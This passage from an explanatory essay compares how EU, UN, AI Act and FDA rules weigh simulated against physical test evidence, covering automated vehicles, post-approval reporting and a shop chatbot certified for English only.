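These tests are far too few to establish a death rate, and the minimum lane-keeping test lasts only five minutes. But they can show that a vehicle brakes later than its simulator predicts, which would cast doubt on thousands of simulated results.

The track tests are also partly artificial, because the dummies only need to match real road users in the characteristics that affect the vehicle's sensors. The minimum list of physical tests doesn't include wheelchair users, though the vehicle may have to detect them. The authority can add such a test. If it doesn't, the manufacturer must still show that the vehicle can safely handle untested conditions within its declared limits, but it may use simulation to do so. Wheelchair users could therefore be represented only in simulation, even though the rule requires physical tests.

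### Reports after approval

Manufacturers have to keep collecting evidence once their vehicles are on the road. They must immediately report any collision in which the automated system was active and someone needed medical help as a result. They have a month to report certain other problems they need to fix, such as a vehicle driving outside its declared conditions. Every year, they must show that the vehicles' performance in use is consistent with the assessment made before approval. OpenAI's comparison of forecast and actual failure rates serves the same purpose.

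The yearly report must include newly identified scenarios that matter for safety, so the authority can learn about situations that nobody thought to simulate, but only after people have encountered them.

### The new UN rules

The UN's vehicle forum adopted its first international rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules comprise UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) and a Global Technical Regulation for countries with different approval systems, including the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then decides whether to adopt all or part of the Global Technical Regulation.

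Both rely on a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. The proposed global regulation (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026) combines virtual, track and real-world testing with monitoring after release. UN News (2026) reports that all test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. Another proposal from June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs) would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

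GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that when Japan's representative presented the drafts in March, he said they depended more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach lets manufacturers choose tests that suit their vehicles. It also requires assessors to notice what the manufacturer's argument leaves out, whereas a fixed list of tests guarantees that someone runs each one.

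### Can generated evidence stand alone?

For vehicles, the EU's 2022 text rules out approval based only on simulation, and the UN's approach combines simulation with track and road tests. Article 10 of the AI Act neither accepts nor excludes a wholly synthetic test set. A provider could try to rely on one, but would have to argue that it represented the people and setting concerned, and would probably need real data to do so convincingly. For US medical devices, the FDA's nonbinding guidance leaves the decision on whether to accept synthetic evidence to the review of each application.

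A vehicle manufacturer can measure a braking distance on a track and compare it with the simulated one to the centimetre, so the stricter vehicle rule isn't a sign that vehicle simulators are worse than language models at imitating reality. If authorities still want physical tests when the comparison is that direct, the case for requiring real conversations is stronger when a language model plays the customer.

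### When a system has no defined use

All these rules depend on someone defining what the system is for. This is difficult for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users may ask for a poem, a diagnosis or help with a tax return. Its developer can't assemble test data that represent the intended users of every possible application. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which CMS says have applied since August 2025. Once a company adapts one of these models for a specific purpose, such as screening job applicants, an assessor can ask whether the test data represent those applicants.

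A narrow intended use also makes a claim easier to support, but only if the system stays within that use. Under the EU regulation, an automated vehicle must detect when it is reaching the limits of its declared conditions and stop safely. If a manufacturer has tested a shuttle only in dry weather, the shuttle must be able to detect rain and stop, and a "not for use in rain" warning in the manual is not enough.

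The shop could apply the same principle by certifying its chatbot for English only and passing messages in other languages to staff. A program can identify Portuguese fairly reliably. It would be much harder to identify customers who write in English but phrase their requests in ways the generator never imitated. Those customers would fall within the certificate's stated limits, so the chatbot would not pass them to staff.
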